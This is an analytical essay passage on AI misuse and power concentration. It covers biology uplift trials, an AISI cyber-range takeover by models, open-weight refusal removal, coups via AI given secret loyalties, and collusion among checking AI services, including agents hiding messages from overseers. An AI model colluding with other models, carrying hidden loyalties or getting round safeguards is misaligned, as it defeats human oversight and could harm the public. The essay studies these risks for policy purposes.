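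Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory over eight weeks. Using harmless materials, the participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training and a statement of each objective, but no protocols and no help from staff. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen out dangerous questions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

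Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of its users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

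Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. The models often gave wrong answers in the DNA assembly task, and beginners couldn't tell that they were wrong. Much of the skill also seems to be manual and visual, which video conveys better than text.

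The trial could have missed a real effect for two reasons. So few participants finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and the models it tested date from mid-2025. But an actual attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project.

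Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result when they tested tasks that people can do at a computer. They gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (range 2.63 to 6.87) as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison.

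I would not lean hard on the comparison with experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The experts also worked without AI, while the novices had ample time. Zhang and colleagues describe a roughly fourfold rise on one test as the most extreme case, so the headline figure of 4.16 cannot be a plain average of the gains across tests. The participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, and a few found some of the questions online.

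Nearly 90% of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite their safeguards. The models often did better alone than when a novice directed them.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists smaller trials that show the same difference between work on paper and work in the laboratory. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A laboratory trial with eight people found no evidence that AI helped, and another with ten found a trend in its favour but was too small to be conclusive. A trial that did not depend on laboratory work found a 2.53-fold improvement with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and a 1.70-fold improvement with the smaller Sonnet 4.

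In 2025, AI helped beginners a great deal with the intellectual part of laboratory work but only a little with the practical part. This is reassuring about that year's models, but it is much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026, or about people who already have laboratory skills and lack only one piece of specialist knowledge. No public trial of comparable size has tested either.

### A hacking test with no planted way in

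A cyberattack requires no physical work. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Two OpenAI models did so before the end of the year. The designers of earlier test networks had deliberately included a route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that Zero Energy had no such route and had stronger security controls.

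The models were connected to the network without login credentials and told to gain administrative control of the part that held the company's research. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

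The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

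Haigh thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds. AISI regards the result as a minimum, since better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved it. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The objective is the most important detail for the choice of paradigm. It was narrow, somebody else set it, and the work ended when the model met it. Breaking into the network was therefore a bounded task by Drexler's definition and required no lasting goal, even though the model had to plan and act with a great deal of autonomy for 15 hours.

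### What a different kind of AI would change

An attacker with an agent only has to state the aim, while one using separate services has to know which tasks the project needs, assign them in the right order and notice when an answer is wrong. The novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues were bad at this, which is why the models did better without them. A paradigm that keeps a person in charge of each step therefore hinders attackers, especially the least skilled, who are also likely to be the most numerous.

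Having to combine several services is less of an obstacle to misuse than it looks, because a skilled person can write a program that combines them and then share it. It also matters less in biology than in hacking, since a trained biologist may need only one correct answer.

Who runs the model may matter more than how agentic it is:

| System | What the user must be able to do | Can the developer monitor and refuse? | Can the developer withdraw it? |
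|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent | State the aim | Yes, often with the whole plan in view | Yes |
| Hosted services or predictor | Divide the work and combine the results | Yes, but each request reveals less | Yes |
| Published agent | State the aim and supply computers | No | No |
| Published services or predictor | Divide the work, combine the results and supply computers | No | No |

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can check requests, close accounts and fix a weakness for all users at once. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), the internet security engineer Eric Rescorla judges these safeguards modestly effective. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests and add filters that check its inputs and outputs. Both methods are unreliable because people can phrase a request in endless ways and the same model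 can respond differently to the same words. Researchers have bypassed the refusals of various models by rewriting a forbidden request as a poem.

Scale makes filtering harder still. Rescorla cites a report that OpenAI was handling over 2 billion queries a day in 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that one query in 10 million is part of a plan to do serious harm, and that a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The filter would catch 198 of the 200 dangerous queries, but it would also flag about 2 million innocent ones, so only about one flag in 10,000 would be correct. A developer can do better by looking at everything an account has asked over several months, but only if the user keeps to one account and one company.

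None of this applies once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run the model without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing. Rescorla describes this retraining as fairly straightforward, with little loss of performance. The developer can't take the model back when somebody discovers a new way to misuse it. Rescorla concludes that well-funded attackers will have AI whatever the leading companies do, and that at worst they will have to supply their own computers and use a slightly older generation of model.

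The delay before open-weight models match the leaders at cyber tasks is getting shorter. AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025 and now puts it at 4 to 6 months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's easier network test. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which completed the same test in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed. Moonshot then published the model's weights. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models, but that its safeguards did not block offensive cyber work. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

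#### Moonshot's attempt to leave the knowledge out

With its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026, Moonshot tried to prevent the model from learning to hack, rather than relying on refusals, which retraining can remove. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company had noticed material on cyberattacks in two stages of training, one in which the model learns from text and one in which it does practice tasks for reinforcement learning. It removed the material from both and kept general programming.

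The finished model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports. The filtered model therefore failed twice as often, but it still outperformed its predecessor, so the precautions cancelled only part of the improvement. Moonshot published the model's weights in November.

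Filtering probably had a limited effect because finding a flaw in a program takes the same understanding as writing a good one. Moonshot could remove hacking material from the training data, but it had to keep the programming skill its customers want. Filtering might work better in biology, where some dangerous knowledge is more specialised, though an attacker with enough data and computing could train a published model on the missing material. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid publishing weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability, and a model somewhat behind the best hosted ones meets that aim.

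A standard of this kind compares each new model with what is already available. The American developer Reflection did the same for biology. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3 in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small for statistical significance. The comparison makes sense for one company, which adds little danger by releasing a model no more dangerous than a rival's. But if every company reasons this way, each release can be slightly more capable than the last and still pass, and these small increases can add up to a large one that nobody decided to allow.

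### Do defenders gain as much?

Anything that helps an attacker find a flaw can help a defender find it first. Drexler extends this point in chapter 32 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, arguing that capable services would exist before any hostile superintelligent agent, so people could use them to build strong defences unopposed.

The argument assumes that defenders can prepare before a hostile agent exists to interfere. That assumption fails for misuse, because hostile people already exist and can use each new service as soon as it goes on sale. Defenders get a head start only if developers give them early access to a model or keep safeguards on the public version. Published weights follow 4 to 6 months behind, so the head start lasts about that long.

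Whether half a year is enough depends on what needs fixing. The NCSC tells organisations to fix known flaws within hours, and AI can help with that. Old control systems in the energy industry are harder to fix, because many were built before anyone planned to connect them to the internet and some cannot run modern protection. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* summarises the NCSC's annual figures, which show that 88% of incidents among large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. This is encouraging because defenders already know the remedies, but they have failed to apply them for years, and that failure does more harm when attacks are cheaper.

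Rescorla thinks attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time, despite some progress in using AI to secure software. Since he doesn't think anyone can stop sophisticated users from misusing models, he would put more effort into limiting what the misuse achieves. This is demanding, because if defences stop 90% of attacks and AI makes attacks five times as common, the defences have to stop 98% to keep the number of successful attacks the same.

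Attack and defence are less evenly matched in biology than in computing. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines overnight, but vaccines take longer because people have to make, test and administer them. However, a biological attacker needs physical materials, which gives the DNA companies a chance to stop the attack that has no real equivalent in hacking. Wittmann and colleagues improved this defence without changing any AI model, and it protects people whether attackers use agents, services or predictors.

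### What would settle it

None of the evidence so far shows AI without goals of its own enabling a catastrophe. The drug-design and protein studies were done only on computers, the laboratory trial found a modest benefit at most, and the network test ended in the takeover of one small simulated company. OpenAI sets its "Critical" level for cyber at a model that can, without human intervention, produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. But the level describes what a model can do to computers, and a cyberattack would kill on a catastrophic scale only if many essential systems failed together and stayed down.

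For biology, the most useful single experiment would be to repeat the laboratory trial with current models. The forecasters surveyed in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* said that if a repeat found AI making novices five times as successful, they would associate that with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 trial was large enough to detect a fivefold effect on its core tasks, and it clearly did not find one. Such an effect would have meant about 33% of AI users finishing instead of 6.6%. Detecting a doubling of the success rate is harder and, by the usual formula, would take about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of success.

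A better trial would also include people with a degree in biology, because the danger may come from a trained person who lacks one skill. Participants would carry out a harmless project from obtaining the materials to finishing the product. One group could use an agent, and another could use the same model limited to answering questions. If both groups did far better than people without AI, misuse would be a serious danger under every paradigm. If only the group with the agent did, avoiding agents would remove much more of the risk from misuse than its advocates suppose.

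The equivalent test for cyberattacks is against defenders who fight back with their own AI. AISI plans to start future runs both inside and outside the network, which will show whether the models can get in without a setup error. If attackers using models with published weights still beat well-equipped defenders, at a few hundred dollars an attempt, that would be strong evidence that bounded AI can do damage on a very large scale.

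## Control of the models, chips and data centres

Terrorists and thieves have to buy, steal or download AI services. The people who run the services already have access to them, and can also change how the services work and decide who else may use them. If a few people run most AI systems, control is concentrated whether the systems are agents or services.

Splitting AI into services divides the work among them, but one company could still own them all. For example, the same company could sell a hospital demand forecasts, supplier comparisons and order drafting. Someone with sole control of a complete set of services could do about as much as the owner of an obedient agent, though they would have to combine the services.

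### Three routes from selling services to dominance

In 2019, the year of Drexler's report, the cryptographer Wei Dai described three ways a world of AI services could give one group a decisive strategic advantage.

In the first scenario, a company pays for its research by selling AI services and keeps the underlying technology secret. Dai compared it to a search engine company and thought it could last longer than a laboratory funded by investors. The company might eventually become strong enough to win an open war against the rest of the world. Or it might change all its services at once, so that a large part of the thinking done on Earth began to serve the company's interests. This second outcome could happen even if the company were no richer or better armed than everyone else, as long as everyone else relied on it.

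The second route is to sell coordination. Dai imagined a company whose AI serves as chief executive for other firms and promises to coordinate fairly among them. Each new customer makes the service more valuable to the next. Suppose 60 of a region's hospitals let provider A manage their purchasing and 30 use provider B. A hospital that joins A can pool its orders with 60 others, so B has to offer something worth 30 extra partners to compete. A rule requiring A and B to work with each other's customers, as email companies do, would remove this advantage and could block the route.

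The third route starts from a service that other services use. Many such services may be natural monopolies, because building one good version and selling it to everybody is cheapest. In this invented example, a hospital buys from four companies and believes that it has spread its risk:

| Service | Seller | Language model it uses | Cloud it runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Company A | M | X |
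| Supplier comparison | Company B | M | X |
| Order drafting | Company C | M | Y |
| Recall and quantity check | Company D | N | X |

Anyone who can alter model M can influence three of the four services. They could slightly inflate the forecasts and one supplier's ranking, and have the orders written to match. The pharmacist would see three companies agreeing. Only the check runs on a different model, and it might pass the orders if the quantities looked plausible. If Company D switched to M to save money, the check would no longer be independent. An accidental fault in M would affect the same services, but someone who introduces an error deliberately can keep it small enough to escape notice.

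The operator of cloud X also has access to three of the four services, including the check. It could certainly switch them off, though altering a model's answers unnoticed would be harder. Dai pointed out that the controllers of several low-level services could each have a decisive advantage at the same time. A critic replied that they would not wait, because taking over the world is worth so much that even a small chance of success justifies an attempt. Dai answered that they might be too cautious to try.

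Both could be right about different people. Suppose an owner worth $100 billion can take a gamble that leaves them with either $100 trillion or $1 million. An owner who cares only about the average result should take it if the chance of success is above about 0.1%, while one who values each tenfold increase in wealth equally should take it only if the chance is above 62.5%. Dai's answer therefore makes everyone's safety depend on a few owners' attitudes to risk.

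### Does automated research favour a single leader?

These routes are less likely if many groups can build equally good AI. In chapter 33 of his report, Drexler expected research to stay spread across many organisations, with far more AI capability in the world at large than in any one system. But he also thought competitive research would require large-scale computing, which few organisations can afford.

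In chapter 34, he argues that automated research is compatible with either strong or weak centralisation. AI development was decentralised when he wrote, and automating its tasks would not force them into one organisation. But automation would probably increase the advantage of companies with private tools and large resources. If those tools sharply accelerated progress, wide gaps could open between competitors, and the leader alone would in effect have the strongest abilities.

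The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a follower is always *L* months behind and capability doubles every *D* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

$$2^{L/D}.$$

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

Capability here means roughly how much research a laboratory's AI can do. The follower stays six months behind, but that delay comes to matter much more. The lead could also lengthen if the leader used its better tools to improve faster than the follower. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes this as possible but not certain, since a burst of progress might stall and let the others catch up.

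Drexler saw some advantage in centralisation, because a single centre would be easier for a government to control. Alternatively, governments could encourage organisations to hold different parts of the capability, so that each depended on the others and could see some of their work. His services model allows both arrangements, so it gives no protection against the worse one.

### When nobody has to agree

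Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that rulers and plotters have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can delay an order or warn the public. Once AI can do their jobs and obeys whoever controls it, a small group with that control could seize power without persuading them.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how strong this check is. If a plot needs *n* people and each would independently refuse or expose it with probability *r*, the chance that nobody does is

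$$(1-r)^n.$$

With *r* at 1%, a plot that needs 1,000 people has about 1 chance in 23,000 of getting through, while one that needs 20 has an 82% chance. Real soldiers don't decide independently, and many join the side they expect to win. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. The calculation therefore overstates how much the need for many people protects us, but plots that need more people are still less likely to succeed, and coups in mature democracies have been extremely rare.

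80,000 Hours describes three ways to gain control of enough military AI for a coup. A government might openly train the systems to obey its leader instead of the law. Someone at an AI company might give the systems a secret loyalty, which later models could inherit if the company used these systems to build them. A group with much better hacking tools might instead take over military systems built by others. Secret loyalty is the military version of altering model M, and it would be hardest to detect if the plotters had better AI than the people checking for it.

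#### Would AI without goals make this worse?

Reliable AI services would probably make a coup more attractive in one respect than a monolithic agent would, because a plotter who relies on the agent has to worry that it will take power for itself. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* notes that plotters using a misaligned system would have to trust it to carry out the coup, and could not easily use people to keep it in check. Suppose that a coup has a 40% chance of succeeding, and that a misaligned agent would betray its owner after half of all successes. The plotter's chance of taking power and keeping it is then 20% with the agent and 40% with reliable services. Everybody else loses power in 40% of attempts either way.

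AI that is less able to act does, however, give some protection against a seizure of power, because it leaves more for people to do. A pure predictor could advise a general on which regiments would resist a coup, but people would still have to arrest the ministers. This protection lasts only while the predictor is kept separate from machines that act. Bounded services give less protection, because a drone could carry out a bounded task, such as guarding a road until six in the morning, without any view about who should govern.

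Russell's deferential machines would hinder a coup only if they served everyone it affected, since most people don't want one.

None of the three designs determines who gives the AI its orders. Developers could train military systems to refuse unlawful commands, or require several independent officials to approve dangerous ones. A bounded service can have such limits without having goals, just as a cash machine has a withdrawal limit. But a leader who can retrain the system can remove these limits, so they work only if the person they restrain cannot change them.

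### Who has the chips and the data centres

Building and running advanced AI takes specialised chips, and a few companies dominate their supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. According to the market researcher TrendForce, Taiwan's TSMC took about 70% of the revenue from making chips to other companies' designs in the second quarter of 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that chips designed by Nvidia supplied over 60% of the world's AI computing power.

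Ownership of data centres is less concentrated. Synergy Research Group put Amazon's share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at 29% in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. These figures include ordinary computing as well as AI. In Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers from early 2025, 75% of the computing power was in the United States and 15% in China. Companies owned about 80% of the dataset's computing power, up from 40% in 2019. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world total, and the shares have probably changed because companies have built a great deal since.

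Competition regulators often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The three cloud companies contribute 29² + 20² + 13² = 1,410 and the many smaller ones add little, so the cloud market is below that threshold. TSMC's share alone contributes about 4,900 to the score for its market. A government may be able to give orders to every data centre on its territory, so the same calculation can treat each country as one owner. Epoch AI's figures then give 75² + 15² = 5,850. A market can therefore look fairly competitive when measured by company while one government has authority over most of it.

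The stages also give different kinds of power:

| Stage | Who controls it | What they can do | When users would feel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | One company | Refuse new machines | After years |
| Chip manufacture | Mainly one company | Refuse new orders | After months |
| Cloud data centres | Three large companies and many small ones | Cut off a customer | At once |
| Hosted models | A few leading developers | Withdraw, restrict or alter a model | At once |

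Control over the stages of the AI supply chain with the fewest suppliers takes effect most slowly, because existing chips keep working after a supplier stops selling new ones. Control takes effect fastest at stages with more competition, which gives some protection as long as nobody can command all the competitors at once.

### Four and a half hours in June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that this meant disabling both models for all customers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. The programmer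 Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. Willison (2026) recorded its last reply shortly before 9:59 p.m., when he received an error message with an instruction to use an older model. Anthropic had described the product as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it was unavailable about four and a half hours after the order.

The government was concerned about a method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that the method it had seen was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It supported a power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process. Four days or four weeks of outside testing might have settled who was right, but the order was issued before any such testing.

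Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes how the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that an export needs a licence. The department had often used such letters for sales of chip equipment to particular buyers in China, but the Anthropic directive was the first to cover every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown adds that the department's opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat using software remotely as an export, and that a bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. S&P Global (2026) reports that a month later, the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that no such review was required.

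On 26 June, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to a small group vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. The restrictions on Anthropic ended on 30 June, less than three weeks after they began, according to Aaj TV's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

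This episode did not depend on the models being agents, since the government could have withdrawn a predictor or a translation service with the same kind of letter. It is direct evidence that a few officials can take away a leading AI system and then choose who gets it back first. It is much weaker evidence that anyone can use that power to dominate, because the government did not gain control of what the models did, and customers could still use other models.

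The motive for the order is harder to establish. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the order may have been retaliation for the company's attempt to limit military uses of Claude. The swift reversal doesn't favour that explanation over an honest overreaction to a security report. Because the law let one department act in private, outsiders had little chance of telling which explanation was right while it mattered.

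The arrangements have since become more regular but not much more open. In August the administration reportedly finalised a framework for frontier models and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center considers the framework voluntary only in name. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, though he does not say when. He compares the National Security Agency (NSA) to a secret regulator and on the whole approves of its role.

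### A discovery that few people may see

VandeHei also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA worried, among other things, that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them did.

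On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat and that newer, quantum-resistant standards were unaffected. They had restricted access to the findings and said they were withholding their methods and "exact discovery timelines", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. Three days earlier, the head of the internet company Cloudflare had said publicly that he had been briefed on something important and could not yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

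People at a few companies and one intelligence agency decided who could have this knowledge, whereas the restriction in June applied to a product. The two companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, while American and British officials have set a general target of early 2031. Before then, anyone with the methods and enough computing power might be able to read what slower organisations still protect with the old standards. A company or agency inclined to abuse its position would have several years to do so.

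That is possible, but there is no evidence that either company or the NSA intends it. Publishing the methods would spread the power more evenly, but it would also make them available to criminals. Policies against misuse often concentrate control in this way, because a dangerous ability is easier to guard when few people hold it, and restricting it gives more power to those who guard it. The companies' early warning reduces the problem, because organisations can replace their encryption without knowing how the attack works.

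### Rivals, open models and courts

The strongest evidence against a single company taking control is how often rivals develop the same capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses separately, within months of each other. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reports the two companies' warning that American companies are not the only ones advancing. The secretive company Dai describes would need a lead that others cannot close, and these findings give little reason to expect one.

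Open-weight models make such a lead even harder to maintain. AISI estimates that they are 4 to 6 months behind the leading models at hacking, and nobody can withdraw them once they are published. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers could have kept using it when Fable 5 disappeared.

However, a group that gets a copy of the model still needs chips to run it. A group with a hundred times as many chips can run a hundred times as many copies, and so finish a shared task sooner or work on many more tasks at once. A delay of 4 to 6 months is also short only while progress is fairly slow. If capability doubled every month, a model 5 months behind would be 32 times less capable by the same measure.

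Competition between companies is also a weak check on a government that has authority over all of them. Within two weeks in June, the two leading American developers both restricted their newest models at the government's request or order. For a while, customers could not get the best model from either company without approval. Chinese developers are outside the American government's authority but under the Chinese government's. Having developers under separate governments does more to prevent one government from dominating the world than to protect the citizens of either country from their own government.

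Legal checks worked in June, but slowly. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. The House committee asked its questions in July, after the controls had been lifted. Legal limits are more likely to deter an official who expects to be in office and answerable the following year than someone who plans to remove the courts' power before then. An unpublished order is also hard to challenge if people don't know it exists.

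80,000 Hours points out that powerful people who would lose from a takeover have strong reason to prevent one. At present they include the heads of rival companies, generals, judges and legislators. I would put more weight on this incentive than on open models.

People's resistance to a takeover matters as long as the takeover needs their cooperation or can't overcome their objections. Obedient AI could allow a takeover to succeed without their cooperation and despite their objections.

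### Measuring whether control is narrowing

Market shares alone won't settle the matter, because the hospital's four suppliers looked independent until somebody listed the models and clouds they relied on. A government could ask the operators of power grids, banks and hospitals for the same list. If most of their services relied on one model or one cloud, and that proportion rose each year, Dai's third route would be opening, however many brands were on sale.

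A list doesn't show how hard it would be to switch to another model. The June shutdown was an unplanned test of this. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* advised companies to find every tool that could call the suspended models, reroute it, and record which substitute they used. Those records could show how long the switch took and how much the work suffered, though regular drills would provide better evidence. The owner of any one model would have little power over essential services that could switch within a day and do nearly as well, but could make demands if the delay grew from days to months.

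The most useful figure is the gap between each leading laboratory's best internal system and the best one available to outsiders, measured in doublings of capability as well as in months. A gap that stayed at one doubling would be good evidence against one laboratory pulling away from the rest, but growth from one doubling to three would be a serious warning, even if the gap in months stayed at six.

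The risk of a coup should be measured separately from market competition, by counting the people who would have to cooperate before someone could secretly alter a widely used model or turn military systems against their own government. Auditors could count them by tracing the permissions each step requires and checking whether one person can grant several of them. A fall from hundreds of people to five would be alarming however competitive the market is. The best evidence that a coup still requires many people's cooperation would be a stable number that includes some people outside the organisation who are free to speak.

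## Failures that hit many AI services at once

An ordinary fault in a shared model can harm everyone who relies on it, even if nobody has tampered with the model. This weakens one of the main safety arguments for AI services, that many separate systems can check one another. Suppose five services inspect each of a hospital's drug orders, any of them can stop an order, and each misses one dangerous order in a hundred. If they miss orders for unrelated reasons, all five will miss the same one about once in 10 billion dangerous orders. If they always miss the same orders because of a shared fault, one dangerous order in a hundred will get past all five, the same rate as with a single service.

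### Collusion and coincidence

Drexler argues for such checks in chapter 20 of his report, which considers superintelligent systems that answer questions, some of them perhaps deceptively. He argues that some of these systems could check the others because collusion is fragile, contrary to the familiar objection that they would cooperate in the deception. Collusion gets harder as the number of systems grows and as they differ more in abilities, knowledge and roles. It is easiest among a few similar systems that deal with each other repeatedly, can observe each other's actions, and can succeed even if some don't take part.

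Developers can avoid these conditions, and Drexler thinks they would often do so anyway to get better answers. In his scheme of rival planners and critics, a single honest critic could expose a bad plan. Each service would also start every task with no memory of earlier ones and see only the information it needs, so it would have little chance to coordinate with the others.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies in which language-model agents in markets colluded without being told to, by dividing up products or competing less. These results don't contradict Drexler, because sellers who deal with each other repeatedly and can see each other's prices meet some of his conditions for collusion. The paper also cites work on agents that hide messages in innocent-looking text. This is a bigger problem for his argument, because such agents could coordinate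 when their developers believe the agents are separated.

Two services can approve the same bad order without coordinating. If both learned from texts that give the wrong maximum dose for a drug, both will let the overdose through. Most of Drexler's precautions don't prevent this. Erasing a service's memory doesn't correct the dose it learned, and another critic that learned from the same texts will miss the error too. Of his conditions, only diversity protects against both shared mistakes and collusion.

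### Why services end up alike

Chapter 16 of the same report gives a strong economic reason for services to be alike. When *N* copies of a system pool their experience, developers gather a given amount in 1/*N* of the time, and the training cost per copy is 1/*N* of the total. Drexler's example is Tesla, which was then making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. He thought a car that learned only from its own driving could not compete.

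Pooling also makes each user safer on average. If developers fix every new error promptly after it first appears, each of *N* users has at most a 1/*N* chance of being the one it harms, or 1 in 10,000 for 10,000 hospitals that share an ordering service. But this limit assumes the error appears in one place first. If a large supplier changes the units on its price list from milligrams to micrograms on 1 January, all 10,000 hospitals may order the wrong amount that morning, before the developers can fix the error.

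The average number of failures doesn't measure the danger of many services failing at once. Suppose each of 10,000 hospitals has a 1% chance per year of losing its ordering system. If the causes are separate, about 100 hospitals lose theirs in a typical year, and the other 9,900 can lend them drugs. If all the hospitals share a single cause, nothing goes wrong in most years, but about once a century all 10,000 lose their systems together and none can help the others. Both cases average 100 failures a year.

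Drexler could reply that the hospitals can split into several pools. With five separate development programmes, each hospital would pay five ten-thousandths of a training budget instead of one ten-thousandth, which is still very cheap. But each programme would have only a fifth of the experience, so rare errors would take longer to find. If the programmes shared data, they would become more alike. Pooling therefore gives each buyer a reason to join the largest pool, though it doesn't force everyone onto one system.

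### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Reliability engineers have studied common-cause failure in machinery for decades. They look for whatever the components share, such as a design, a maintenance crew or a damp room. The simplest model reduces all of this to one number, β (beta), the fraction of each component's failures that have a shared cause. If each of *n* services fails with probability *p*, the probability that all of them fail together is about

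$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^n.$$

The first term is the chance of a shared fault, which stops every service. The second is the chance that all *n* fail separately at the same time. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, leaves out the second term because it usually adds very little.

In the hospital, *n* is 5 and *p* is 0.01. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, β is 0.1 and the formula gives 0.001 + 0.009<sup>5</sup>, which is almost exactly 0.001. About 1 dangerous order in 1,000 then gets past all five services, compared with 1 in 10 billion if their failures were independent.

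| Fraction of failures with a shared cause (β) | Two services both miss | Five services all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

With β at 0.1, a hospital that goes from two services to five becomes only slightly safer, but one that keeps its five services and reduces β to 0.01 becomes ten times safer. It should therefore spend money on making the checks different before it buys more of them. Even with β at 0.1, the five services are worth having, because they are ten times safer than one service alone. But multiplying their five failure probabilities together exaggerates their safety by a factor of 10 million.

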